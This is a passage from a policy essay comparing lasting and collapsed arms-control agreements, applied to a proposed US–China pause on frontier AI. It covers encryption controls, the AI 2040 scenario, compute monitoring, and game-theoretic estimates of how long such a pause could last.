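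The table also leaves out two features, either of which might explain some of what is attributed to substitutes. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful agreements served disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival at once. His main example, the ABM Treaty, lasted 30 years and then collapsed, so serving many aims was not enough to save it. Scharre and Lamberth think that earlier bans make later ones easier, as ancient taboos against poison may have done for chemical weapons.

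### Is every restraint a special case?

Some scholars would reject comparing restraints feature by feature. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, warned about drawing lessons from a single case and about biases in the historical record. On this view, the nuclear test moratorium ended because of Khrushchev, Berlin and the military pressures of 1961, and coding the case as a row of letters leaves those causes out.

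The strategist Colin Gray went further, arguing that political relations decide the outcome, whatever the agreement's design. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, summarises Gray's conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". In Gray's view, hostile states cannot agree on limits that matter, and friendly states do not need them. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, similarly argues that the United States cannot reach meaningful agreements with China and Russia today because they want to overturn the stability it wants to preserve.

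The table partly supports Gray. The restraints that lasted are mostly ones that required the parties to give up little, and limits on the main weapons of hostile powers tended not to last. But "unimportant" is too strong. The 1963 treaty ended most fallout from testing, and its parties were hostile when they signed it and for most of the next 25 years. If a restraint counts as unimportant because rivals kept it, no evidence could count against the theory.

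The objection that every case is unique is a serious problem for the claim that substitutes make restraints last, because that claim depends on the cases being comparable. The objection barely affects the negative findings, since one clear counterexample, such as the naval limits, is enough to show that a feature does not guarantee that a restraint will last.

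## What does the corrected record imply for slowing AI over decades?

People who want to slow AI usually cite precedents, and people who think it cannot be done cite different ones. Few of them compare restraints that lasted with restraints that collapsed. A proposal can therefore copy features that the failed restraints also had, or overlook how little the lasting ones required of anyone.

### Which precedents people choose

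In 2025 Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The earlier works often studied the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy, while recent ones focus more on later treaties and institutions. At least ten discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, as a model for AI, although most such analyses also stress the model's limits.

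These works do include failures. Some take the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and concludes that secrecy would give a leading AI developer little time for safety work. But governments never adopted the Baruch Plan, and the Manhattan Project example concerns leaked secrets. The lessons Hatz reports include almost nothing about why restraints in force later ended. For example, one work uses the INF Treaty to show how to tell permitted systems from restricted ones, but doesn't draw lessons from the treaty's collapse.

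Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Survivorship bias matters little for that purpose, since one example is enough to show that something is possible, but it matters more when someone copies an institution because it survived.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, so the selection may reflect their biases. Still, two of the four histories include failures. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations. American controls on encryption also failed, and they are a closer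 parallel to controls on AI than most weapons treaties are.

In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for business. The National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. It first tried to stop the research, then reached a compromise with universities in 1979. Over the next two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. But banks, hospitals and online shops came to need it, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost business to foreign rivals. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. New laws and court cases then weakened the controls, which were largely gone within a few years.

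These controls count as a collapse under the definition used here because the security agencies wanted to keep them. They also fit the pattern among the fourteen restraints compared earlier. The technology was valuable, the weakened version that firms could export was a poor substitute, and officials could not reliably stop software and knowledge from spreading.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI. Governments would block large training runs by controlling compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. The proposal draws on three restraints, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The paper lists weaknesses in each of the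 four, such as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none of them is a restraint that collapsed.

These precedents support the claim that governments can jointly control dangerous technologies. They give weaker support to the view that a pause must be legally binding, because the list leaves out the binding treaties that collapsed. Al Ramiah and colleagues support that view better by arguing that the incentives to abandon a voluntary AI pause would be too strong.

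AI Impacts' project on resisted technological temptations includes, by design, only cases in which someone held back. To learn when people resist such temptations, its researchers would also need cases in which people gave in.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists argue that restraint has happened more often than people think. Maas supports this argument with a list of technologies that nobody built. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) adds cases in which protesters may have helped. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968. Germany phased out nuclear power, and Europe had an unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although both technologies had powerful commercial backers. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and looked for examples of successful restraint, so these cases can't show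 how often protest works.

The best reply is that many of the technologies in the examples were easy to give up. Harvard researchers shelved an outdoor test of technology for reflecting sunlight after Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council objected. Harrison concedes that a university is probably more sensitive to public pressure than a company that has invested billions. Even Sweden's decision was easier because its leaders thought a small arsenal would deter little and cost too much. Similarly, hardly anyone wanted to break three of the six surviving restraints compared earlier.

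Sceptics also select their cases. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out much of the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually adopted the technologies they had resisted. Harrison replies that a delay of decades could be extremely valuable even if every restraint fails in the long run, a standard by which Suleyman's examples are successes.

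A second reply to the sceptics is that a country gives up little by not building a machine that it expects to escape its control. Most weapons, by contrast, mainly threaten the other side. But governments would have to share that expectation and act on it. In 2024 Vermeer judged that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks, noting that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause had ignored the call. Vermeer added that a serious incident might change this.

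### The pause in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, is an unusually detailed scenario for slowing AI. The group presents its main plan, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. They let AI advance under a shared limit, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

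Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and then move the chips to data centres that each side could audit.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait fifty years. The agreement would probably fall apart, as New START did after Russia suspended it and as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did in barely two years. Someone might use the untraced 1.5% of chips to develop a dangerous system, which is estimated in the scenario to take more than a decade. Chips and training methods would also keep improving, until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI. *A short summary of AI 2040* makes a stronger claim about the agreement, that it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades.

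Alexander cites two precedents, both agreements that ended, and leaves out the 1963 test ban and the present halt in testing. The choice is partly reasonable, because limits on strategic weapons are a closer parallel to slowing AI than a ban on bombs in orbit, but two collapses cannot show how often such agreements fail.

### How AI scores

The table scores a US–Chinese pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems) against the nine features used earlier. The scores reflect conditions in late 2026, and question marks again show which are doubtful.

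| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | N | Companies and armed forces both want more capable AI |
| Substitute | Y? | The parties could keep using less advanced AI, but it might not satisfy a government seeking a decisive lead |
| Clear line | N? | A compute limit is a clear number, but better methods let developers achieve more within it |
| Seen from outside | N? | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
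| Few parties | Y? | The United States and China lead, but cheaper training would add others |
| Equal terms | Y? | Both would face the same ceiling, though it could freeze one side's lead |
| Binding | Y? | A formal agreement could be binding, but nobody has concluded one |
| Steady balance | N? | A small change in method or computing power could shift the lead |
| Slow return | N | Chips and researchers would remain in place |

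Four of the fourteen restraints lacked all three features that separated lasting restraints from failed ones (low value, a substitute and ease of detection from outside). The 1958 moratorium and New START collapsed, and the Baruch Plan and the 1964 missile freeze were never adopted. An AI pause without a good substitute would belong in this group.

If there were a good substitute, the pause would look more like the INF Treaty, which lasted 31 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. If outsiders could also detect an important breach, the closest matches would be the 1963 test ban, the present halt in testing and the naval limits. Two of those three have lasted. These groups are too small to give odds, but they suggest that designers of a pause should try to provide good substitutes and make important breaches detectable.

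Plan A offers a large substitute. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the scenario, AI would still do so much that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. But a substitute can alarm rivals, as the cruisers built under the naval treaties did. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise more than ninefold in ten years. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor.

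AI differs from most of the weapons in the record because private companies are developing it. Governments had to give up their own bombs and battleships, but an AI pause would mainly restrain companies, which could lobby against it, just as the software industry opposed encryption controls. But a government can order a company to stop, and only a few firms can afford frontier development today.

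Monitoring would depend on those same companies. A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, needs cooling and relies on few suppliers. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Inspectors checking its work might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how a leading laboratory trains its models. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

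Better analysis would help inspectors detect a banned training run, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same records. A government would have to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI to analyze the data handed over today. Daley therefore examines a weaker agreement, under which each side would declare large training runs in advance. A leader who expected a lasting advantage from finishing first might not accept even that.

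### The agreement clock

A pause can also become harder to keep even while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing AI but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower cheats later in the pause, it has more compute than it had at the start, so it catches up to where the leader stopped faster.

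The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. If its research speed stays constant, it catches up in

*T* = (1 / *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* / *a*)

months, where *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap a month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's research. Catching up takes 12 months, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. If the follower's research speed has doubled a year later, catching up takes only 8.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research continues to accelerate, gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two.

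Monitoring has to detect cheating within that time. In Gan's main example, a country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the country is caught cheating, its rival restarts and both return to the race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep that 32% chance. But neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

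| Change to the main example | Last month when both countries would still accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

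Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but omits the secrets inspectors might learn, which could make an agreement harder to keep. A country that cheated despite the deterrent would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Gan applies this test to Plan A, whose pause is to last from 2035 to 2040. The basic example would fail well before 2040, but Plan A might last longer. If auditors sent every new chip to a monitored site, a secret project would have to rely on chips already hidden, and that stock would grow little. Better training methods could still make those chips more useful. A government could also seize the monitored data centres, but the other side would notice.

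The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, however, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final level first after the pause ends. *AI 2040* focuses on the risk of a hidden project gaining a decisive military advantage, which may help explain why it estimates more than a decade while Gan estimates months.

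### Five years and thirty years

If the chance of collapse in any year is *h*, the chance that a pause lasts *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The first three rates below are the earlier estimates for the eleven adopted restraints, under progressively stricter ways of counting. The 10% rate is hypothetical and represents a much more fragile pause.

| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years |
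|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 94% | 88% | 68% |
| 2.1% | 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 3.2% | 85% | 72% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

The first three rows do not support the claim that a long pause would almost certainly collapse. But most of the restraints behind those rates covered something less valuable than frontier AI, so the rates may be too optimistic. The choice of rate also matters far more over thirty years than over five. For a pause to have an 80% chance of lasting five years, its annual risk of collapse can be at most 4.4%, and that limit falls to 0.7% for thirty years.

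Gan's clock suggests that the risk might rise over time. If the annual risk started at 2.1% and grew by a twentieth of its value each year, the chance of lasting five years would be 89%, compared with 90% if the risk stayed at 2.1%. The chance of lasting thirty years would fall much more, from 53% to 24%. Five years of a successful pause would therefore be weak evidence that it could last for thirty.

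A plan for decades would need to stop that growth in risk, most obviously by limiting the production of chips as well as their use. One contributor to *AI 2040* argued in AI Futures Project's online discussion that heavy limits on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's results support the general idea, since compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the clock most. But limiting chip production would mean giving up some of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

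A decades-long slowdown would need to cover smaller computers as well as large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that gathers large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine its limits. If developers had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, officials would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running them. The paper concludes that avoiding such systems would be much cheaper than containing them.

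Limits on research are harder still. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic warned that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and called for restrictions on sharing such ideas. A co-author of the scenario replied that these restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant noted that if both governments learned of such a method, each could use it secretly. A five-year pause might end before anyone found such a method, but a thirty-year pause would have to plan for its discovery.

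The terms of a decades-long agreement would have to change as technology improved, because a compute limit that stops a dangerous system today might permit one later. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise the limit. Each revision would let the parties repair the agreement, but also reopen old disputes, as Japan did over the naval ratio. A thirty-year pause would also span seven or eight American presidential elections, compared with one or two for a five-year pause, so it would need support from politicians who had no part in negotiating it.

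A long pause would need to catch cheating before training finished. The nuclear powers agreed on a test ban less than two years after their testing moratorium collapsed. But once someone has trained a dangerous AI and copied it, a new agreement can't ensure that every copy is deleted.
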